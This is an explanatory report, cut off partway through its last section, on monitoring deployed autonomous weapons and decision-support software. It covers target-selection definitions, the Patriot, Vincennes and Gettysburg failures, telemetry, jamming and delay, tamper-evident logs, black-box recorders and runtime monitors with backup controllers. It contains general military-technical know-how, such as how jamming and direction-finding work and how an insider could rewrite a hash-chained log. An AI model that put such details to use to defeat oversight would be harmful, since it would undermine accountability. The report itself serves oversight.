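# Real-time monitoring of deployed autonomous military systems and the metrics used to track accountability

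## Autonomous military systems and the purpose of monitoring them

Autonomous military systems are machines and programs that carry out military tasks without a person directing each step. They include flying drones, uncrewed boats, air-defence batteries that can fire by themselves, and software agents that sort intelligence or propose targets. Armed forces want them mostly for reach and speed. A drone that needs no radio link keeps working where the enemy jams radio, and an automatic battery can respond to a volley of missiles faster than its crew could handle them one by one. Real-time monitoring of such a system means observing it as it operates, with little enough delay that a person or another machine can still change what it does.

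Crews already monitor most drones in use today, though nobody calls it monitoring. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that hitting a target with a single small drone in Ukraine or Russia takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds and a commander who decides whether to strike. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, so it has a strong reason to automate those jobs. The United States is also moving toward automation, and its Autonomous Warfare Command is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Removing the crew also removes the monitoring it did, so somebody has to design a replacement.

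### Three classes of weapon

Definitions usually start with the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a policy directive better known as Directive 3000.09. It classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target rather than by how sophisticated the machine is.

A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the targets that an operator has selected, though its software may track the target, time the attack and steer the weapon. The American Switchblade 600 is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until its operator finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. According to the 2026 Just Security article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, earlier versions could keep chasing a selected target after losing their data link, but a person mostly flew them until the final dive.

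Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The Israeli Harpy has arguably done so since about 1990. It searches for radar emissions and attacks the emitter without anyone choosing the particular radar. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that Harpy follows a simple tracking rule and behaves predictably. Autonomy in this sense therefore requires no machine learning.

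An operator-supervised system is an autonomous weapon system that a person can watch and override while it operates. The American Patriot air-defence missile system is an example when its crew switches it to "auto-fire". *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes how the battery engages targets by itself in this mode, whereas the crew decides whether to engage in manual mode. The Department of Defense's definition of operator-supervised systems requires a design that lets operators end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", so on a strict reading, a weapon whose override works too late does not qualify.

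The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can be unclear. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group" instead of a single target, and the department accepts a particular formation of enemy tanks as such a group, but not a whole model of tank. Just Security describes a case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for single tanks nearby, neither the article nor the directive settles whether anyone has selected those targets. The weapon may have become autonomous in flight without any change inside the drones, and only someone monitoring the swarm would know.

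Observers also disagree about which weapons are already autonomous. Just Security reports that the Russian V2U drone, in use since February 2025, can find, choose and attack a target with no operator involved. A CSIS paper by Bondar and Mande says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that the V2U comes closest, but it later describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. Much of the disagreement is about definitions. Bondar and Mande require a machine that takes a goal and plans its own route and method of attack. The Pentagon requires much less, so Harpy would probably meet only the Pentagon's definition.

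### Software that only recommends targets

Some military AI is decision-support software, which does not fire weapons. It filters sensor feeds and intelligence, flags what seems important and may nominate targets, and a person then acts on the output or ignores it. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon made a formal programme in March 2026.

Blanchard and Bruun distinguish autonomous weapons from software that only makes recommendations by how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that identifies a civilian as a combatant will attack unless something prevents it, but the same error in a recommendation causes harm only if somebody believes it and acts on it. Monitoring a weapon therefore focuses mainly on the machine's behaviour. When software makes recommendations, how often users reject them, and whether they reject the incorrect ones, matters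 as much as the software's own behaviour. Blanchard and Bruun warn of automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output over one's own judgement, which can reduce the user to a "passive approver".

Bondar and Mande would widen the definition of a weapon to include some of this software. They argue that a program that assigns targets and decides when to strike is selecting the targets, regardless of which weapon carries out the strike, and should count as an autonomous weapon system once no human operator intervenes. They are right about where the decision is made. But because their definition requires that no human intervene, it still excludes a program whose recommendations a person really weighs. Inspecting the software can't show whether people do weigh them, because that depends on how they use it from day to day.

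### Why testing cannot replace monitoring

Armed forces need to test a weapon before fielding it because it can fail on a range without hurting anyone. But these tests cover only one version of the system, under conditions the testers chose, and their results go out of date. Armed forces therefore also need to monitor the system in service, to see whether it still works under conditions that nobody selected in advance.

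Models that learn from data are often brittle. Their performance drops quickly when the place, weather or other conditions differ from their training, even in ways a person would think irrelevant. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a weapon whose makers train it on many landscapes but validate it only in temperate Europe. Each round of tuning fits the model more closely to Europe, so it may do badly in the tropics even though its training data included tropical scenes. Tuning can therefore improve a weapon's test scores while making it perform worse elsewhere. The example is hypothetical, but the mechanism is familiar from civilian machine learning.

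Enemies make autonomous systems harder to test. The Department of Defense requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt, and its list of possible causes of failure includes jamming, decoys and spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals). Testers can stage the countermeasures they know about, but not those an enemy invents later after studying wreckage.

A test result applies only to the software version tested, and every update changes the weapon slightly. The department therefore wants changes retested to make sure they have not degraded critical safety features. Before fielding, senior officials must also verify that a monitoring regime is in place to catch changes in the environment, in the data going into the system and in how people use it. Changes in use are the easiest to overlook, because a unit can give an old drone a new task that its tests didn't cover without changing the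 software.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held for the US standards agency NIST. It notes that many AI systems can give different outputs for the same input, so one successful run is weaker evidence of reliability than it would be for ordinary software. The paper focuses mainly on civilian generative AI, which is very different from a missile battery, but its six kinds of monitoring still apply fairly well to military systems. They cover questions such as whether the system keeps working as intended, whether people understand it, whether attackers can misuse it and whether its use complies with the rules. The paper also found that validated methods and even shared terminology are still at an early stage.

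### The monitoring loop and its three speeds

Monitoring is a loop of four steps: observe the system, compare its behaviour with what is expected, decide whether the difference matters, and act. For example, an uncrewed patrol boat with orders to stay inside a marked area reports its position (observe), and software checks that position against the boundary (compare). The boat is 200 metres outside. A supervisor judges that a current has carried it there (decide) and orders it back (act). A machine can do any of these steps, and must do all of them if the boat loses its radio link.

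People tend to skip comparing a system's behavior with a stated expectation. If a video feed comes without one, a tired operator will supply whatever expectation is convenient. The Department of Defense sets an expectation that a machine can check. A weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended and, if it cannot, must break off or get further input from its operator before continuing.

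The same monitoring process serves different purposes over different timescales. Over seconds, the aim is to stop an action already under way. Over days, engineers compare many machines to find a fault that no single crew could recognise. Over months, investigators and commanders review what happened and determine who was responsible.

The Patriot's worst known failure shows all three. On 25 February 1991, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track and intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 Americans. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, traced the failure to a software fault that caused a tracking error, which grew the longer the system ran. The battery had been running for over 100 hours, and by then it was searching the wrong part of the sky. In the final seconds, even an alert crew would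 have had nothing to override, since a missing track looks much like an empty sky. A check that compared running time with a tested limit would have warned the crew well before that.

The slower loop, which runs over days, nearly worked. GAO found that two weeks before the strike, Army officials had received Israeli data showing some loss of accuracy after eight hours of continuous running. After comparing the data and deciding on a fix, they changed the software, but the corrected version reached Dhahran on 26 February, one day after the strike. Three of the four steps had succeeded, but the last came too late to help the people in the barracks. The review over months ended with the agency's report in February 1992, nearly a year later. It recorded a clear gap between tested and actual conditions, since the Army had never before used the Patriot against Scuds and had not expected it to run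 continuously for long periods.

### Effectiveness, control and accountability

Monitoring can measure three things, and a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on the others. Effectiveness is whether the autonomous system does its task correctly. Control is whether people can see what it is doing and change it in time. Accountability is whether anyone can later trace a decision or a failure to the people behind it, explain it and put it right.

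Suppose a navy installs an automatic gun at a harbour mouth. In one month the gun destroys 97 of 100 attacking hostile drones, but also a survey drone that belongs to the port. It fires three seconds after a target appears on the supervisor's screen, and a stop order takes five seconds to reach it. Its event log stores the sensor image behind every shot and the name of the officer who switched on automatic mode. On these invented figures, effectiveness is high and accountability is good, since an inquiry could establish within a day how the survey drone came to be shot down. But the supervisor has no control over any single shot, because even an immediate stop order would arrive two seconds late. Better image recognition might spare the next survey drone, but it would not give the supervisor control. The inquiry should ask why an officer chose automatic mode with a link that slow, rather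 than why the supervisor failed to press stop.

American policy has begun to separate these ideas. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines two aspects of effectiveness: reliability, which means performing as required under given conditions, and robustness, which means maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended range. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. A system can fail on either part of that last definition. The harbour gun's supervisor can watch it but cannot correct it, while the operator of a drone with a working stop command but no video can stop it but cannot see what it is doing. The White House holds commanders and agency heads accountable for keeping the use of AI within the Constitution and civil-liberties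 law.

### "In the loop" and "on the loop"

Public debate mostly uses different terms, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches to the Pentagon's classes. A person is "in the loop" of a semi-autonomous weapon, "on the loop" of an operator-supervised one, and "out of the loop" of a fully autonomous one. The loop here is the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, not the monitoring loop described above. Directive 3000.09 itself does not use the word "loop".

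Terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "on the loop" do not reliably rank systems by how much control a person has. The Congressional Research Service counts fire-and-forget missiles as semi-autonomous because a person identifies the target, but the person who fires one may be unable to call it back. The supervisor of an automatic battery, who is only "on" the loop, may be able to halt each engagement until the moment of firing. The person firing the missile has more control over the choice of target, but the supervisor may have more control over correcting a mistake, which is usually what matters for monitoring.

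The same weapon can also operate under different degrees of human control, so no single label reliably fits it. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said the operator still makes the final decision on each target. A change of policy or a setting could let the same drone attack without that decision. Simmons-Edler and colleagues raise a similar concern about loitering munitions that switch between human-authorised and machine-executed attacks depending on the mission. They would prefer to base oversight on what a system does rather than on what people call it.

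Even when the label "in the loop" is accurate, it does not describe the conditions under which a person makes decisions. It applies both to an operator who approves forty recommendations an hour from a screen and to one who spends an hour on a single target with the raw video and a lawyer in the room. The official American standard does not specify those conditions either. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the Congressional Research Service explains as covering broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. A commander can make all of those decisions before launch.

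## What a system records and sends: telemetry, data links and event logs

Telemetry is the data about its own state and surroundings that a system sends to its operators while it works. Supervisors can react only to what they receive, so telemetry has to arrive quickly, though it can be sparse. An event log is the time-stamped record of inputs, machine outputs and human actions that a force keeps for later review. It can arrive hours late, but it needs detail because investigators can reconstruct only what the force stored.

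### From the sensor to the archive

Suppose a drone is searching for a missile launcher. Its camera takes 30 pictures a second, and a recognition model on board reduces each to a box around an object, a label such as "launcher" and a confidence score. Software compares these with the mission settings, which might permit an attack only inside a marked area. The radio sends the operator the box and a heavily compressed picture, and a ground station displays them on a map beside tracks from other units. The operator acts or does nothing, and someone later copies the data to an archive.

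Errors can enter at any of these steps. Compression can blur away a red cross that the camera captured, or the ground station can attach a label to the wrong track. Investigators need records from both the vehicle and the operator's console to find where an error occurred.

On 3 July 1988 the crewed American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the aircraft and displayed the data, and the captain decided to fire. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the Aegis tapes held the position, motion and transponder signals of every contact, second by second. They showed the airliner climbing continuously from take-off. But 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire,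 a crew member began reporting that it was descending, as an attacker might.

So the radar was right, and the error arose somewhere between the console and the captain. The official investigators never satisfactorily explained it, but the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* offers an explanation. The captain asked about the aircraft by its track number, 4474, after the computer had given the airliner a different number and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet. The answer he received, "descending", was correct for the jet. Investigators can find a mix-up like that only if they can compare the machine's track numbers with what people said.

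### What a record of one engagement should contain

The hypothetical harbour gun described earlier shot down a survey drone that belonged to the port. A useful record of that engagement might look like this.

| Item | Invented entry | What an inquiry can check |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor input | Radar returns and camera images from first detection to impact | Whether the sensors could distinguish a survey drone from an attacker |
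| Model version | Recognition model 4.2 | Whether this version passed the tests |
| Confidence | "Hostile drone", 0.91 | How close the gun came to holding fire |
| Rule settings | Automatic mode; fire above 0.85 and within 2 km; name of the officer who set this | Whether the gun obeyed its settings, and who chose them |
| Operator display | Red symbol from 14:03:05, no picture | What the supervisor could have known |
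| Human action | Stop order at 14:03:07 | Whether the supervisor tried to intervene |
| Time | Shot at 14:03:08, stop order received at 14:03:12, all from a common clock | What happened first |

The model version ties the record to a particular set of tests and legal reviews. If a log lacks the version, nobody can tell whether any review covered the machine that fired. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes building legal rules into machines. Under its scheme, each military system would be registered with the state of its model, and the weapons review would be tied to that registered state.

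"Rule settings" should include instrument settings. Early in the Vincennes engagement, an operator picked up a transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner never sent that code. The operator had pointed his equipment at the airfield the airliner took off from, and the range setting did not follow the airliner as it flew away, so the code may have come from another aircraft. A log entry reading "F-14 code received" would be accurate but misleading unless the log also recorded the range setting.

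Logs need a common clock because an error of a few seconds can reverse the recorded order of events. Suppose a supervisor presses stop at 14:03:07, but the link is too slow and the gun fires at 14:03:08. If the gun's clock runs two seconds slow, its log puts the shot at 14:03:06, and an inquiry would conclude that the supervisor reacted only after the shot. Many military systems take their time from satellite navigation, so an enemy who jams navigation may also corrupt the timestamps.

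An event log can record an operator's commands but not the intent behind them. *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures* (2016) compares two logs of a drone that strayed into restricted airspace. In one, the pilot commands a left turn; in the other, the drone turns left without any command. The logs distinguish pilot error from machine error, but to learn what the pilot intended, investigators have to ask her and accept that she might lie. Inaction is even harder to interpret, because four seconds without a button press could mean that a supervisor agreed with the machine or that he was looking at another screen.

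Software agents need a somewhat different record. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to log an agent's inputs, the tools it used, its outputs and its reasoning, including plans it rejected. *KYA* (2026), a logging framework for such agents, stores the full text of requests and responses, along with the decisions of the people who approved them. It keeps this evidence separate from the running counts that feed performance scores, which can't explain why a person approved a particular target.

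The US road-safety regulator sensibly says that a self-driving car should record enough detail for someone to reconstruct the circumstances of an event. *Fast or Accurate?* (2022) discusses this test and explains why it is difficult to meet when many fast computers work together. Making sure that every machine has logged every event in the right order takes time, which a system that must react in milliseconds may not have. A drone swarm would face the same trade-off, and its members may also be out of contact with one another.

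### What the operator saw

Engineers tend to log what the machine does but not what the operator's screen shows, and without a record of the display, the log cannot establish what the operator could have known. Suppose a drone's log contains a sharp picture of a school bus, and the operator approved the attack. She may have received the picture and ignored it, or the link may have been so poor that she saw only a red symbol marked "vehicle". The drone's log would be identical in both cases, but an inquiry should look closely at the operator if she saw the picture, and at whoever let her approve attacks from a symbol if she did not.

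On 21 December 2024 the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18 jets. It hit one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other. *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) reports that Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours earlier that evening. The jets appeared as "unknown" rather than "friendly". The Navy's investigators blamed, among other things, the crew's "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and the friend-or-foe equipment were working. *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (Defense-Aerospace) lists faults the crew described, including out-of-date friend-or-foe video and missing displays for one type of identification signal.

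To determine whether a crew ignored a warning or never had one, investigators need a record of what the display showed, including the age of the data, because even a complete archive of sensor detections would not settle the question. A twelve-second-old position looks just like a fresh one unless the screen marks it as old.

Aegis tapes from the Vincennes let investigators reconstruct every "button action" at the main consoles and what the consoles displayed at the time, which is more than most modern drone logs would allow. But a record of a display shows only what someone could have learned from it. The correct altitude was available, and the crew still reported a descent. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who reviewed the case, suggested that the Navy look into showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large shared screen. The ship also taped many radio circuits, but the investigators'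 list of taped circuits doesn't include the internal net that the senior officers used. For the fatal altitude reports, the investigators relied on what the crew remembered saying.

A force can record a display by saving images of the screen or by saving the incoming data and redrawing the screen later. Saving the data takes much less storage, but the redrawn screen will match the original only if the display software worked properly at the time, which may be what investigators doubt.

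### Bandwidth decides what people see live

A 200-byte status message can hold a vehicle's position, speed, fuel level, operating mode and a few fault codes. Sending one message per second takes 1.6 kbit/s (200 bytes × 8 bits), so 50 vehicles need 80 kbit/s. A modest video stream takes 4 Mbit/s, so 50 streams need 200 Mbit/s, or 2,500 times as much.

Storing the data is easier than sending it. Two hours of one video stream at 4 Mbit/s take up 3.6 GB, which fits on a cheap memory card, and the status messages for the same period add 1.44 MB. After the vehicle returns, a 1 Gbit/s cable can copy the video in about half a minute.

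If the 50 vehicles share a 1 Mbit/s radio link, the status messages leave 920 kbit/s, less than a quarter of what one video stream needs. If a still picture takes 100 kB, the whole force can send slightly more than one picture a second, so each vehicle can send one about every 43 seconds. Nearly all the video has to stay on board until the vehicle returns, and software on the vehicle has to select which pictures are worth sending.

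If the recognition model chooses which pictures to send, the supervisor sees only what the model flagged, and will never see an ambulance that it misclassified as empty road. A partial remedy is to reserve a small part of the link's capacity for pictures taken at random or at fixed intervals, so that the supervisor also sees some that the model did not select. The status message can also report how many detections the vehicle has held back, so that the supervisor doesn't assume an empty screen means nothing was detected.

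### Jamming, delay and exposure

Military data links fail often, and the enemy is usually trying to disrupt them. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies as a radio signal, so the receiver can't pick out the signal. Because jamming affects receivers, a link can fail in one direction and still work in the other. A jammer close to the drone may block the operator's commands while the drone's video still reaches a distant ground station, so the supervisor can see what the drone is doing but can't stop it.

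Engineers protect links from jamming in several ways. Mukhina (2026), in *160 grams, 118-km link, and jam-resistance by frequency-hopping*, describes a Ukrainian radio that keeps switching frequencies so that it is harder to jam. Fibre-optic drones trail a cable, so they give an enemy no radio signal to jam. Vivdych reports in *20% to 70%* (2026) that they now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Fibre is close to ideal for monitoring because it can carry good video in one direction and commands in the other, but the cable can snap and it limits how far the drone can fly.

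Links also fail without enemy action, and a monitoring plan that considers only jamming would miss those failures. Ukraine flies some long-range strike drones over satellite internet from control rooms that can be anywhere in the country (Farrell, *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea's highways*, 2026). In October 2026 President Zelenskyy warned that Starlink connections were shutting down on drones flying faster than roughly 130 to 161 km/h, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Fast-Moving Drones Face Starlink Shutdowns at 130–161 km/h, Zelenskyy Warns*. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) describes the disruptions as a threat to Ukraine's progress against jet-powered drones.

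Some weapons can operate without a data link to an operator. Mukhina (2026) explains in *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front* that newer Russian drones navigate by themselves, so Ukraine has to jam their satellite navigation instead of an operator's signal. Murdoch (2026) reports in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* that some can now steer by stored pictures of the ground, which makes them less dependent on satellites. An analyst from a Ukrainian drone regiment told the broadcaster 24 Канал in *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026) that Ukrainian drones increasingly finish an attack after jamming has cut off the operator. Nobody is then watching the final approach, when a mistake about the target would matter most.

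Delay in the data link is a less obvious problem. A drone flying at 40 metres a second covers 60 metres during a delay of 1.5 seconds, so the operator's screen shows where it was, and a stop order takes more time to travel back. Operators can allow for a steady delay if they know about it. A delay that varies between half a second and four seconds is much harder to handle, so each message should include the time the vehicle sent it.

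Transmitting monitoring data can also get a vehicle destroyed, because it can reveal the vehicle's position. An enemy with two direction-finding receivers can take a bearing on the signal from each, and the transmitter is roughly where the bearings cross. Both armies in Ukraine listen for such signals, which puts the operator's transmitter at risk as well as the drone. A commander may reasonably order a boat to send its status in a short burst every ten minutes, or not at all. The supervisor then cannot tell whether a silent boat is following that order, being jammed or sunk. Agreed reporting times help somewhat, because a missed report then suggests a problem. Designers and commanders have to decide beforehand what the vehicle should do by itself between contacts.

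The log may also be unrecoverable. A loitering munition destroys its own recorder when it works as intended, so any data it has not transmitted is lost. *Meaningful human command* (2023), a proposal for written directives that commanders would issue before using autonomous weapons, includes records for after-action review and plans for retrieving damaged vehicles. Retrieval is much more realistic for a boat that has run aground than for a drone that exploded behind enemy lines. For weapons like the drone, it makes sense to send a compact record just before the attack, with one picture of the target, the model's score, the rule settings and the time. If the picture is 100 kB and the rest is very small, sending the record over a 1 Mbit/s link takes about a second. The record will still be lost if jamming has already cut the link.

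### Showing that nobody changed the record

Supervisors need to know that a message came from the vehicle, and investigators need to know that nobody has edited the log. Cryptography can provide much of this assurance in four steps.

1. The vehicle and the ground station share a secret key. For each message, the vehicle calculates a short tag from the message and the key, and sends it along. The station repeats the calculation. If the tags match, someone with the key wrote the message and nobody altered it on the way.
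2. Each message carries a counter. Without one, an enemy could record a genuine "inside the area, no faults" and replay it an hour later.
3. For the log, the vehicle uses a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. Changing the data changes the fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find other data that gives the same one. The vehicle calculates each fingerprint from the new entry together with the previous fingerprint: hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ). If someone edits entry 40 of 1,000, fingerprint 40 no longer matches, and neither do the 960 after it.
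4. At intervals the vehicle sends its latest fingerprint to someone who does not control the log.

These steps add little data traffic. A 32-byte tag on every 200-byte status message raises the load for 50 vehicles from 80 to about 93 kbit/s. Small computers can also keep up with the logging. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) reports processing more than 130,000 entries a second in under 5 MB of memory. That system arranges the fingerprints in a tree instead of a chain, so an investigator can check one entry among 100,000 with about 17 fingerprints. This could suit a military inquiry, where a force may agree to release the record of one engagement but not the rest of the mission.

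The fourth step is easy to skip, but without it the third loses most of its value, because a person who controls the entire log can edit entry 40 and recalculate every later fingerprint so that the altered log still passes the check. *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a system's administrators can still tamper with a hash chain kept only on that system. It also distinguishes detecting a change from establishing who made it, which takes other evidence, such as access records. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) similarly objects that a log whose integrity depends on trusting the operator is unreliable when the operator is a party to the dispute. The unit that holds the log is usually a party to any dispute over a strike, so the fingerprints should go to an inspector or a separate command.

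Another protection is to change the key after every entry and erase the old one, a method that goes back to the late 1990s. An enemy who captures the vehicle then finds only the current key and cannot forge earlier entries, but can still write false new ones.

An intact chain shows only that the entries have not changed since the vehicle wrote them, at least up to the last fingerprint that somebody else holds. It cannot show that the vehicle recorded everything that happened or that the entries are true. If an enemy feeds a patrol boat false satellite signals, the boat will log a wrong position, authenticate it and chain it correctly. Investigators can catch the error only by comparing independent sources, such as the boat's compass and speed, its camera images, or another vessel's radar. If a drone sends out a fingerprint before it explodes, the fingerprint proves that a log existed, but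 nobody can recover the log's contents from it.

### The ethical black box and IEEE 7001

Aircraft have carried flight recorders since 1958, and modern recorders store over 1,000 measurements. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that robots and autonomous systems should carry an equivalent. They argued that investigators would need it to discover how and why a robot caused an accident, and so establish who was responsible. A later paper, *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), lists what the recorder should store, including sampled and compressed camera images, the commands sent to motors, and the robot's high-level decisions.

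*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a first draft of an open standard for a robot's data recorder. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot interfere with the robot. Each record carries both the recorder's time and the robot's, in case their clocks differ. When the memory is full, the newest record overwrites the oldest. This is sensible for a care robot, because investigators will probably arrive soon after an accident. But on a three-hour patrol, a recorder with room for one hour of video would erase footage of an engagement in the first hour before the vehicle returned, unless something had locked that footage.

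The draft has other weaknesses as a model for weapons. Its checksum detects accidental damage but not deliberate editing, because anyone can recalculate it after changing a record. Apart from bookkeeping data, the robot's clock time is the only thing every operational record must contain. Sensor readings, decisions and reasons are optional, and there is no standard field for an operator's display.

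The engineering association IEEE has a broader standard, IEEE 7001-2021, which grades how transparent an autonomous system is to each of five groups, such as users, safety certifiers and accident investigators. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) summarises the draft version. For investigators, level 1 requires a device that records the robot's surroundings. Level 2 adds time-stamped sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs. Level 3 requires a standard format and a record of high-level decisions, level 4 adds the reasons for those decisions, and level 5 adds tools for visualising the log. No level in this summary mentions what the user was looking at, and the Vincennes tapes of 1988 recorded more on this point.

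Level 4 is also hard to meet with neural networks, because their inner workings are hard to translate into reasons. The drafters worried that an explanation produced by the system could itself introduce errors. Keeping the raw input and the exact model version as well is safer, because investigators can then rerun the model and test the explanation. A system counts as compliant if it reaches level 1 for a single group, and level 1 for users is a manual. A weapon with a good manual and no recorder could therefore qualify, and the drafters warn that claiming compliance without further detail is misleading.

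The black box has had a few small civilian trials. RoboTIPS, the research project behind it, staged mock investigations with a care robot in 2022 and a toy robot dog in 2023. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a February 2024 trial in which volunteers acted out an accident with a powered exoskeleton. The recorder captured 12 values a second. When the wearer fell, all of them dropped to zero at once, and the investigators concluded with high confidence that the power had failed. They reached only a low-confidence finding about an earlier scuffle, in which the wearer may have pushed a colleague. The recorder showed no arm movement, but an unplanned fault had stopped it from capturing data from the muscle sensors. That fault is a good reason to have a recorder report its own failures while somebody can still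 fix them.

RoboTIPS presented findings from its mock investigations in Paris in February 2025. More recently, *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) describes a related framework that links each robot decision to the evidence behind it, which takes about 0.12 milliseconds per decision. In 500 simulated decisions with sensor noise and failures, its developers could reconstruct 98.1%. They have not yet tested it on weapons or on a physical robot. The overall rate also does not show whether the ten or so decisions they could not reconstruct came during the simulated failures, the moments an investigator would most want to see.

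## Automatic safety checks and backup controllers

Designers put some limits into the software on board the vehicle. If a drone heads out of its permitted area, a human supervisor has to notice, decide what to do and send an order over a link that may be slow or jammed. An onboard computer can make the same check ten times a second without any link. A runtime monitor compares the system's behaviour with a stated rule while it runs. If the system is about to break that rule, a simple, well-tested backup controller takes over.

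### Turning a rule into a number

"Stay at least 20 m inside the boundary" is clear enough for a person, but software needs to know what to measure and for how long. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for rules about measurements that change over time. *RTAMT* (2025), which presents a software library for building monitors, describes it as an extension of an older logic to real-valued signals and real time. In this language the rule becomes:

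G[0,T] (d(t) ≥ 20 m)

Here d(t) is the drone's distance inside the boundary at time t, and G means "always" from time 0 to time T. The operator F means "eventually" and suits rules such as "turn away within 10 seconds of an abort order".

Monitors often calculate robustness rather than a yes-or-no answer, which would not distinguish a comfortable flight from a near miss. For an "always" rule, robustness is the smallest margin over the period, which here is the minimum of d(t) − 20. If the drone records distances of 120, 60, 25 and 40 m, the margins are 100, 40, 5 and 20 m, so the robustness is 5 m. The average margin, about 41 m, would hide the close call. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) explains that a positive value means the system kept the rule, a negative value means it broke the rule, and zero is inconclusive. For an "eventually" rule, the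 monitor takes the largest margin.

The result's accuracy depends on the sampling rate. If the four readings are three seconds apart and the drone can fly at 20 m/s in any direction, it could have flown from 25 m to within 2.5 m of the boundary and back out to 40 m between the last two readings. The true robustness would then be −17.5 m, even though every recorded reading satisfied the rule. Faster sampling or a wider margin narrows this gap.

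A monitor can combine several rules by taking the lowest robustness among them, but only if the units are comparable. The designer has to rescale a margin of 5 meters and a margin of 5 seconds before comparing them, and the choice of scale determines which rule looks closest to failing.

Rules that refer to the future are also hard to check in flight, because the monitor has received only part of the signal. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) handles this by rewriting rules with a bounded response time into equivalent rules that refer only to the past. The verdict on "turn away within 10 seconds" then arrives up to 10 seconds late, which is fine for a log but useless for preventing the breach. Signal first-order logic can also express some rules that signal temporal logic cannot.

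### The Simplex arrangement

Robustness calculated from recorded data measures past behavior. A drone with a 5 m margin may be turning away from the boundary or flying straight at it, so a monitor that has to prevent a breach must also predict where the drone will go.

Most designs that act on such predictions are based on the Simplex architecture. In this design, a complex controller, perhaps a neural network that nobody can fully verify, flies the drone in normal conditions. A runtime monitor checks whether the drone is getting too close to a limit. If it is, a switch transfers control to a backup controller, which might simply fly a level turn. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name to a 1998 paper and its use in aerospace to Lui Sha, who in 2001 described the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity".

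This design is attractive because engineers need to prove things only about its simple parts. The complex controller can misbehave in unforeseen ways, as long as the monitor catches the consequences in time. Engineers can also replace that controller without redoing the rest of the system. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that the design was originally meant for testing new controllers and updating them safely while a system was running. Armed forces are supposed to retest a weapon after each software change, so the design could save them a lot of work, but only for the behaviour that the monitor covers.

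Everything depends on switching early enough. Suppose a fixed-wing drone flies straight at the boundary at 20 m/s. The monitor needs 0.5 s to detect the problem, and the backup controller needs 3 s to turn the drone. If the drone keeps its full speed toward the boundary throughout, it covers:

20 m/s × (0.5 s + 3 s) = 70 m

The switch must therefore happen at least 70 m before the boundary, or 90 m to keep the rule's 20 m margin. A real drone curves away during the turn, so it needs somewhat less distance, but a tailwind of 5 m/s would add 17.5 m and an error in the drone's position could add more.

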